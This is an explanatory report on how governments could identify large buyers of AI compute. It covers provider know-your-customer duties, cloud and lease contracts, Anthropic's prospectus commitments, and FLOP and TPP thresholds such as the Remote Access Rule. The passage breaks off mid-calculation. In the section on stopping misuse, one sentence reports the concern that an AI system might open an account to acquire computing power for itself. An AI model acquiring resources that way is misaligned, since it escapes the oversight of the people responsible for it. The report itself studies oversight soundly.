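# Identifying large AI compute customers: cloud contracts, know-your-customer duties and their alternatives

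## How AI computing power is sold and why governments want to know the buyers

AI developers train and run their models on large groups of specialised chips in data centres. The processing power they use, and the chips and data centres that supply it, are called compute. Many developers rent it. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who holds and who uses the world's AI chips, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Businesses that rent out computing power are called compute providers. They usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw capacity that customers reach over a network and use to run their own software.

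Governments and researchers have proposed using that rental relationship for oversight. The provider would identify its large customers, keep records of what they use and, in some cases, report them. The model for this is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks developed as a standard way to identify clients and verify their identities. International standards against money laundering and terrorist financing now require financial institutions to make such checks, keep records and act against illicit flows of money. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should impose a similar duty on compute providers, an idea Microsoft had already suggested.

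### What each company in the chain knows

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures the Vera Rubin generation of chips for NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips. It uses lithography machines that only one company, ASML, knows how to build. TSMC knows the chips' design and how many it has delivered, but it has no ordinary business reason to know which data centres they end up in.

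The companies that buy chips directly from NVIDIA are often not the ones that will use them. Some cloud companies and AI developers buy directly, but so do distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators, who sell on to others. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, NVIDIA sorts revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be different. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan account for $27.0 billion of that quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue, but much of that hardware goes elsewhere. NVIDIA estimated that 76% of its Taiwan-based customers' data centre purchases in fiscal 2026 went to end customers in the United States and Europe. The company may well know more about individual orders than it publishes, but a regulator who asked only for its list of direct buyers would get the names of many companies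 that assemble servers for others.

The server manufacturer builds the chip into a rack and knows who ordered the rack and where to deliver it. The building at that address may belong to yet another company. At a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, for example, SB Energy is the developer, an affiliate of OpenAI is the tenant for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load, and NVIDIA guarantees part of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion. Such a landlord knows who its tenant is and how much electricity the tenant draws, but it need not know anything about the computing. The tenant may also change. NVIDIA, for example, has signed data centre leases worth $20 billion that it expects to reassign to third parties. The chips can also have more than one owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that data centre developers and outside investors hold stakes in some of the hardware that it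 attributes to a technology company, often through a joint venture.

Once the rack is running, the compute provider takes over. NVIDIA reported that by August 2026 Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. A provider knows the name on the account, the means of payment, the number of chips, the hours of use and basic technical data on how hard the hardware is working. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think this is probably enough to recognise a large training job and work out how much computing it has used, without opening the customer's code or data. The provider cannot tell from this information what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

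The customer is often a reseller, which rents computing capacity and then rents it to others. Microsoft takes some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and supplies it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, now rents part of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. A small cloud company that correctly verifies its customer's identity may therefore learn only that the customer is Microsoft. Each seller needs to know only its own customer to get paid, and only the developer at the end of the chain knows what the chips are computing and why.

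### The forms of contract

A developer can get access to a chip in several ways, which leave very different traces. The simplest is to own it. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, installs them in its own data centres and uses many of them for its own models. The chips it uses this way involve no sale of computing power, so there is no customer to identify. A developer can also rent capacity. Reserved capacity is committed to one customer for a fixed term, often years, and the customer usually pays for it whether or not they use it. On-demand capacity has no fixed term, so customers use it when they want and pay for the time they use. Spot capacity is spare on-demand capacity sold at a lower price, which the provider can withdraw at short notice.

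A customer can rent out reserved capacity it does not need, so a reservation is good evidence that someone will use a lot of computing power but weaker evidence of who that will be. NVIDIA's own contracts are an example. Under what it calls AI cloud agreements, smaller cloud companies buy NVIDIA's equipment, and NVIDIA commits to rent capacity back from them for a total of $36 billion, with payments running past fiscal 2031. The cloud companies may stop serving NVIDIA at any time and sell the capacity to others at a better price, which reduces NVIDIA's commitment. The multi-year reservation is therefore in NVIDIA's name, while the chips' actual user may be a start-up, a research institute or a government.

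### Two units: FLOP and TPP

The rules and proposals count compute in two ways that should not be confused. One is the total FLOP of a job, which measures how much computing it has used, much as kilowatt-hours measure energy. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all the work of training a model.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of one chip's speed. It is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so that a chip does not score higher merely for handling shorter numbers. NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a yardstick, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The current US limit for certain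 foreign customers is 12 million aggregate TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than 2,000 times as many.

Getting from speed to total takes one line of arithmetic:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × utilisation

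Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves in practice. At full speed, 750 H100s running for thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10²³. Running the same chips for a year would multiply the total by about twelve without changing their aggregate TPP. Providers already have most of the inputs for this calculation because, as Egan and Heim point out, they bill by the chip-hour, but they have to measure or guess utilisation.

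### Why compute looks governable

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. The standard argument for regulating AI through chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) and rests on four properties of chips.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy cooling and a power supply that somebody had to apply for. It is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who does, and whoever holds it can disconnect the user. A published algorithm has no such gatekeeper; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since one can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with talent. Few firms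 design or make the most advanced chips. In 2020 TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips at the most advanced sizes, and NVIDIA's share of data centre GPU design was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Those shares are old, but the general point probably still holds, because the dependence on very few suppliers was so deep and new entrants need so long to catch up.

The argument's proponents acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside it. For that, the operator has to report something about its customers and their use, as a KYC duty would require. Sastry and colleagues also warn of intrusion on privacy, leaks of commercially sensitive information, and more power for those who already control the chips. For these reasons, they would leave small-scale computing out of any scheme, so the scheme needs a threshold.

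A duty on compute providers works best if there are few of them, and ownership of AI compute is concentrated enough that a regulator could deal with the largest owners directly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It puts Google first, mainly because of the chips Google designs itself.

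But that is a share of the compute owned, not of the compute rented out. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch compiled its data, and Google keeps much of its fleet for its own use. By contrast, the share of NVIDIA's data centre revenue that came from the very large cloud and internet companies it groups as "Hyperscale" fell to 55% in the quarter to July 2026, from 59% a year earlier, because sales to other customers grew faster (percentages calculated from NVIDIA's figures). This is compatible with the ownership trend, since Google and Amazon also install their own chips, which don't appear in NVIDIA's accounts. The rest of the market includes CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and, by Epoch AI's count, at least dozens more specialist AI clouds. A scheme that covered only the five giants would reach most of the world's AI compute but miss the providers that a customer who wanted to avoid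 questions would be most likely to use.

The other gap is in-house use, where a company supplies its own computing power. Heim and colleagues want their scheme to cover these companies too, so that a developer cannot escape it by declaring that it has no provider. That is sensible, but the company would then be reporting on itself rather than on a customer, with no second party to check what it reports.

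### Three purposes, three sets of facts

Governments want to identify buyers for three purposes. A provider would have to ask different questions for each, although people often discuss them as one.

Among governments' reasons for wanting to know who buys computing power, the one with the most law behind it is keeping advanced chips from restricted countries, above all China. The United States has controlled sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips apparently could therefore rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects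 this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among importers of AI chips. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 now addresses the practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies based on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered and how much aggregate total processing performance (TPP) the customer can access. What the customer computes hardly matters, apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems.

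Egan and Heim argued in 2023 against banning such rentals outright. Nobody can recall a chip after export, and a buyer can pool many small purchases into a large cluster, whereas a cloud provider can monitor how rented chips are used and cut off access. Under a ban, American cloud companies would also lose business and China would be pushed towards its own hardware. The argument depends on providers knowing who their customers are, because the ability to cut off access is not much use otherwise.

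Governments may also want to learn about powerful models while they are still in training, and for that purpose the customer's nationality doesn't matter. An American start-up with American owners passes every export check and may be training the most capable model in the country. The government needs to know which developer is behind the job, whether the job is training at all, and how many FLOP it uses in total. A large bill is not enough to establish these facts. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, and Google and Meta both run large advertising and recommendation systems. Epoch AI estimates that even at OpenAI, only about half of the compute in 2025 went to research and training, with the other half serving users, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments instead of final training runs. The customer's total use therefore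 gives only an upper limit, often a loose one, on the size of any one training run.

The remaining purpose is to stop misuse or halt a training run that has become dangerous. For this, a regulator needs to know what the workload is doing now, which legal person is responsible for it, and whether the provider can suspend it in time. Egan and Heim add that an AI system might open an account to acquire computing power for itself, which is another reason to require a verifiable legal entity. A customer's size is less useful for this purpose than for the others. Large training runs are conspicuous, but a single copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, so a criminal with a stolen model may never become a large customer of any provider. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little compute even to train.

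## Finding the large buyers through long-term contracts

A developer that wants tens of thousands of chips usually has to order them long before it can use them. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A regulator who could read the largest buyers' contracts would therefore know a year or more in advance who was going to control a lot of computing power.

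The proposals by Egan and Heim and by Heim and colleagues start later, once a provider already has a customer to check. The ideas of searching contracts and financial filings for large buyers, and of writing public duties into the contracts, are inferences from how the contracts work.

### What a contract contains

The best public view of such contracts comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, before its planned share listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out the main deals. TPUs are the AI chips that Google designs.

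| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Only on default |
| SpaceX | NVIDIA chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
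| Amazon | Amazon's own chips, among others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA chips | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
| Nscale | NVIDIA Vera Rubin racks | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After such a breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
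| Lambda | NVIDIA chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a facility in time |

The prospectus gives the parties, the type of chip, the money and the dates. It does not give the capacity in gigawatts, the usual measure for data centres. The contracts themselves must be more specific for some of these terms to work. Nscale can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so the two companies need a delivery schedule and an agreed test of whether the racks work. The Lambda contract needs a deadline for securing the building.

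Building leases provide some of the missing information. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors, traces Anthropic through its suppliers' filings. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centres, recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028.

A data centre's power capacity indicates roughly how many chips it can run. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents, holds over 220,000 NVIDIA chips on a little more than 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, 401 megawatts would run about 290,000 chips. The estimate is imprecise because newer chips draw more power and do far more work, but it is hundreds of times the 750 H100s that correspond to the current US limit for certain foreign customers. The lease alone would show that the tenant, or somebody behind it, was a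 very large user.

### Who else sees it

Lenders probably learn the most about large buyers, because a bank that finances chips for a single tenant wants to know who the tenant is, how long it must pay and what the chips would sell for if it stopped paying. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom must cover any gap between what the equipment sells for and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom therefore has a financial reason to keep track of hardware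 it has already sold.

Financing talks can also reveal where a buyer's data centres are. In June 2026, months before Anthropic published its prospectus, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described an earlier loan deal of roughly $36 billion for Google's chips, with data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The account was second-hand, and the deal had not yet closed.

A landlord's tenant may be a cloud company rather than the AI developer. Oracle, for example, had $261 billion of lease commitments in February 2026 that had yet to start, nearly all for data centres and for terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026). The owners of those buildings need not know which AI developer will use them. Utilities learn the site and the expected load, often well in advance because they may have to build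 infrastructure to supply it, but they need not know the developer either.

Auditors can read all of a client's large contracts, because they have to check that the accounts include what the client owes. But they must keep what they read confidential, and they have no reason to ask what the chips will compute. Investors mostly see what the company publishes.

Few of these outsiders can add up a buyer's total compute, because each supplier knows only its own share. Anthropic signed dozens of contracts with former cryptocurrency miners, data centre start-ups, chipmakers and technology giants, and also considered very small deals that might together cover its needs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Only the buyer and those with access to its books can compile the full list of contracts.

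### What companies have to publish

A company listed in the United States must file certain contracts as exhibits to its reports. Contracts made in the ordinary course of business are exempt unless they fall into one of four categories, which include contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent".

SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic show how an early exit right affects this test. In May 2026, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX replied that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers, and that either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence. It did not file the contracts. That argument is reasonable with respect to SpaceX's shareholders, whom the exhibit rule exists to protect. But a regulator looking for large users of computing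 power would want the contracts even if SpaceX could easily replace Anthropic.

A second source is the disclosure that US accounting rules require when a single customer brings in 10% or more of a company's revenue, though the company need not name the customer. SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to "Customer B". Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors found that the payments fell between the monthly rates the two companies had disclosed for their contracts. The firm called the connection "sound and short of certain", which seems right and is enough for a journalist to work with, though a regulator would want the customer's name.

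Whether a customer meets the 10% test also depends on the seller's size. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft is about $7 billion a year if spread evenly. That would make Anthropic the dominant customer of many specialist clouds, but it is far below 10% of Microsoft's revenue.

Companies also report their backlog (formally, remaining performance obligations), the revenue they expect from contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion as a single total in September 2026. According to Primary Ignition, CNBC named NVIDIA, Meta, OpenAI, AMD and SpaceX's AI business among the customers in that backlog, but did not say how much each had ordered.

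This figure can omit short contracts, because the US revenue standard lets a company leave out those with an original expected duration of a year or less. If either side can leave a longer contract without a substantial penalty, it generally counts only for the period in which both are bound, so a three-year rental with a 90-day exit clause may also be left out. Lease accounting rules let buyers keep leases of twelve months or less off their balance sheets.

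Even a large multi-year deal can be missing from the filings. Cape Fear Advisors found that a contract between Anthropic and CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. All these rules exist to inform shareholders about risks to the company, so they reveal large buyers of compute only when those buyers also matter a great deal to a listed company's finances.

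### The scale of the commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ widely because they cover different things. In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus and reported commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The figures for the six partners add up to $518 billion. The other 20% apparently consists of the SpaceX deal, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and an AMD supply agreement expected to exceed $20 billion.

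National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the confidential drafts and the public filing of 26 October. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, with about $320 billion of obligations, and separately reported an aggregate of $895.4 billion. An amendment of 10 November raised the aggregate to $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* had already warned that Reuters' figure was not interchangeable with a later estimate of $807 billion, and the same caution applies here. Much of the increase probably comes from new deals and a wider count.

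About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is not firm, because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic also excluded from the total another $150 billion to $175 billion that it may pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment.

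Payments due soon are more useful for finding large users than the headline total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. Its computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 were $8.95 billion, so the coming year's payments run at about four times that rate. Payments and accounting costs don't line up exactly, but growth this large is still easy to see.

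The suppliers are harder to account for. The amounts for the seven in the table above add up to about $644 billion, using the updated minimum of $121.3 billion for Google that Anthropic reported in November. That leaves about $250 billion, more than a quarter of the $895.4 billion, unaccounted for. Differences in counting may explain part of the gap, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic also mentions other deals without describing them. Even an unusually detailed prospectus doesn't give a regulator a complete list of suppliers.

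OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially for a listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the listing would not come this year. The public figures come mostly from announcements. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists a five-year, $300 billion deal with Oracle, 10 gigawatts of computing capacity from NVIDIA and 6 gigawatts from AMD. If the Oracle deal still stands as announced, it could account for up to 45% of Oracle's backlog, but nobody could tell that from the backlog figure alone. Only OpenAI and its suppliers can confirm what it has committed to today.

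### What the contracts miss

A contract identifies the buyer of computing capacity but gives almost no information about the models trained or run on it. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same contracted capacity can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

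The provider may know more than the contract contains. *甲骨文电话会* (龙), a Chinese-language account of Oracle's results call in September 2026, reports that Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's chief executives, told analysts that OpenAI had trained its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. He also said that Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips there in the quarter. So a provider can sometimes tell which customer trained which model at which site. But Magouyrk named the model voluntarily, after the training had finished, and presumably because it was good publicity. A developer with something to hide would be unlikely to let its provider disclose this.

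Developers that own their data centres are a larger gap in this method. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit to buy chips and build their own data centres. Self-builders also rent some capacity (Meta is an Oracle customer), but a search of cloud contracts would badly underestimate their total compute. They still buy chips under contract, so a duty on chip sellers could help identify them.

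Anthropic is also shifting from relying only on cloud companies towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to the Reuters report. Under such an arrangement, a financing company can own the chips while a company such as TeraWulf owns the building, and neither is obviously a compute provider. The largest item in Anthropic's table, the Broadcom leases, might therefore fall outside a know-your-customer duty that covers only cloud services. But the leases name Anthropic, so a search that included equipment and property leases would find it.

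### Clauses that could carry a public duty

Contracts can also impose rules on the customer, and cloud companies' standard terms commonly prohibit certain uses. A permitted-use clause could, for example, forbid a training run above a certain size until the customer had notified the government. The provider would enforce the clause to the extent that it could recognise such a run. An identification clause would have the customer guarantee that it had truthfully stated who it is, who owns it and what it wants the capacity for. If the customer lied, the provider could end the contract and perhaps claim damages. The identification clause is probably more practical, because it is easier to prove that a customer gave a false name than that it ran a forbidden computation.

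An audit clause would let the provider inspect the customer's records or send in an independent auditor. The auditor's independence matters because few developers would want a rival to read their training records, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models that compete with Anthropic's. Unless the contract also gives a regulator the right to inspect, only the provider can demand an audit, and it may prefer not to.

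Resale makes enforcement harder. A provider can forbid subletting, require its consent to each new user, or make resellers put the same terms in their contracts. But the provider normally has no contract with a reseller's customers, so it usually cannot sue them. It can act against the reseller or cut off the capacity, but a cutoff may also disconnect customers who have done nothing wrong.

Suspension is the fastest remedy because the provider does not need to go to court first. But a provider that suspends or terminates service without clear grounds in the contract is itself in breach, and on contracts of this size the customer's claim could run to billions of dollars. The clause would have to state what triggers a suspension, how long it can last, and whether the customer must keep paying during it.

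All of these are weaker than a duty imposed by law, mainly because the parties decide whether to enforce them. Generally, only the parties to a contract and those it is expressly meant to benefit can enforce it, and the parties can agree to change a clause or waive it. A provider that gets a third of its revenue from one customer has a reason to be lenient. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, so enforcing a clause against it could hurt them as shareholders as well as suppliers. A provider that did sue would usually have to show a loss of its own, and it may have none if the customer pays its bills on time but fails to report a model it should have reported.

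While chips are scarce, the lost revenue may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because a provider can replace a customer it loses. Magouyrk said that Oracle had renewed or resold every chip whose contract expired in the quarter at 20% above the original price, and SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity. This is less true of Google's TPUs, which fewer companies are set up to use, and it would no longer be true if the shortage ended.

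A statutory duty would remove the choice. A regulator could fine providers that ignored it, apply the same rule to their competitors, and protect providers from lawsuits when they suspend a customer in good faith. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines already have to keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Their proposal would give compute providers similar roles as record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers. For example, a provider might have to refuse capacity to a developer without a required licence.

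Contracts would still be useful under such a law, because a provider would need the customer to agree to supply information, accept checks and apply the same terms to anyone who rents the capacity from that customer. Legislators could require those clauses in every contract above a certain size. Providers could then use their contracts to carry out the duty, and neither side could negotiate it away.

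## Setting the amount of computing power that triggers a duty

A law that applied to every contract above a certain size would need a unit as well as a number. Legislators could count the money a customer spends, the chips it can use at one time, or the operations it performs in total. A customer can be large by one measure but not by another. A company that rents 100,000 H100s for less than three days performs as many operations as one that rents 758 of them for a year, but it can use about 130 times as many chips at one time.

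### Spending, capacity and cumulative use

Spending is the easiest measure to check, because both parties know the value of a contract when they sign it. A spending trigger would have caught every deal in the table from Anthropic's prospectus. But the amount of computing a dollar buys varies with the price. $100 million pays for 50 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, but 25 million at $4. Newer chips usually do more work for the money, so a fixed dollar threshold would exempt increasingly large training runs. Contracts may also include storage or networking, and a developer that runs its own chips has no rental contract to measure.

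A capacity threshold counts the chips a customer can use at one time. The provider can apply it to the order, before the customer has computed anything, without guessing how heavily the chips will be used. It covers large training runs and large fleets that only run finished models. Its weakness is that a customer just under the limit can keep computing for years without crossing it. It also counts reserved chips that sit idle.

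A cumulative threshold counts total operations, which is the closest measure of what it takes to train a model. Egan and Heim prefer it and note that the contract will often specify the total in advance, so the provider can make its checks at signing. If a customer buys more capacity as it goes, the provider would have to keep a running total and start the checks before the customer reached the threshold. Otherwise, it might not learn who the customer was until most of the training was over.

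The running total also needs a starting date. Without one, a customer that rented 100 H100s and used them steadily would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about eight years, even if it never trained a large model. Egan and Heim speak of "projects" crossing the threshold, which would avoid this problem, but a provider that sees only chip-hours may not know which of them belong to which project.

### Working out the operations

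To convert chip-hours into operations, a provider needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. National Law Review (2026) lists the H100 at 15,832 TPP. Dividing by 16 bits gives a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This is the "dense" figure, which leaves out a feature that lets the chip skip some zeros and roughly doubles its advertised speed. At 40% utilisation, one chip running for one hour performs:

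9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest threshold that governments have used, takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, equivalent to running 10,000 H100s for about 292 days or 100,000 for about 29 days.

Each dollar in the hourly price of an H100 adds $70 million to the cost of the run. H100s rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so the run would cost $140 million to $210 million. If prices have since risen by the 20% that Oracle reported on renewed contracts, the range is about $170 million to $250 million. These figures cover only the chips for the final run, not the experiments that precede it or the people who design it.

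The answer depends on utilisation and number format, which a provider may not know. At 30% utilisation the run takes 94 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes 56 million. Number format matters even more. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit could reach 10²⁶ in half the time at the same utilisation. TPP corrects for this, but a plain count of FLOP does not. A provider that knew the exact chip-hours could still be wrong about the total by a factor of two.

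### The thresholds so far

| Rule | Trigger | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model | 70 million chip-hours | Revoked January 2025 |
| Same order | 10²⁰ FLOP per second in one cluster | About 101,000 chips | Revoked January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal, September 2024 | The order's figures for models and clusters | As above | Not final when the order fell |
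| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model | 7 million chip-hours | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 26.9 million TPP delivered to one buyer per year, without a licence | About 1,700 chips a year | Never enforced; removed November 2026 |
| Remote Access Rule | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | 758 chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |

President Biden's order set one threshold for the total computation used to train a model and another for the capacity of a cluster. The two fit together well because a cluster at the capacity threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, could complete a training run at the model threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 29 days if it ran at 40% of its peak. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Reaching it would take about 70,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost perhaps $140,000 to $210,000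 to rent.

The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that a company notify BIS if it intended to cross a reporting threshold within the next six months. A company that later fell below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. BIS could therefore have kept track of a developer that trained one huge model and then did nothing else it had to report. The duty would have fallen on whoever developed the model or held the cluster, so a cloud company would have reported the existence, location and total computing power of its own cluster, but not what each customer did with it.

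The European Union set its figure ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. Training at the threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours, which cost about $14 million to $21 million at 2025 prices, so the Act reaches well beyond the few richest developers. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Egan and Heim had suggested starting at about that level, which they expected to capture only a few models at the time.

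### Twelve million TPP in hardware

The Remote Access Rule uses a much smaller number for a different purpose. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the stated target is data centres abroad that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies. National Law Review converted the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP into the number of units it takes to exceed it:

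| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Three GB300 racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, just under the limit, so a customer who rents by the rack would exceed it with a fourth.

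BIS scores a chip that handles several bit lengths at whichever one gives the highest TPP, and the B300's lead over the B200 appears to come from its speed on 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running finished models. A customer training in 16-bit would probably get little more from 223 B300s than from 223 B200s, but only the B300s would exceed the threshold. The B200s would fall a third short of it.

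BIS applies the limit to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that restricted-country companies receive there. Two such companies with 400 H100s each at one site would apparently exceed the limit together, although neither would alone. A more serious gap is that one company could have the same 800 chips at two unlinked sites without exceeding the limit, because the rule does not count a customer's total across unlinked sites. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the counting method as subjects for industry comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

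WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule's exception for small orders would have allowed up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year to any one final recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Rule formally removes the exception.

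The new limit of 12 million is less than half the old limit of 26.9 million, and the difference grows over several years. The old limit was a yearly allowance for buying chips, so a buyer that used all of it two years running would own about 3,400 H100s. The new one caps the capacity that companies from restricted countries can access at any one time, and it does not renew each year. However, the old allowance mostly applied to buyers that the United States had less reason to worry about.

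BIS had also used electrical power as a rough measure of capacity. In guidance issued in May 2025, it told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a 10-megawatt data centre would hold about 7,000 chips, more than nine times the new limit. However, the new limit of 12 million TPP covers only the part of a data centre that serves restricted-country companies, while the 10 megawatts covered the whole building.

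How much could someone do with 758 H100s? Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

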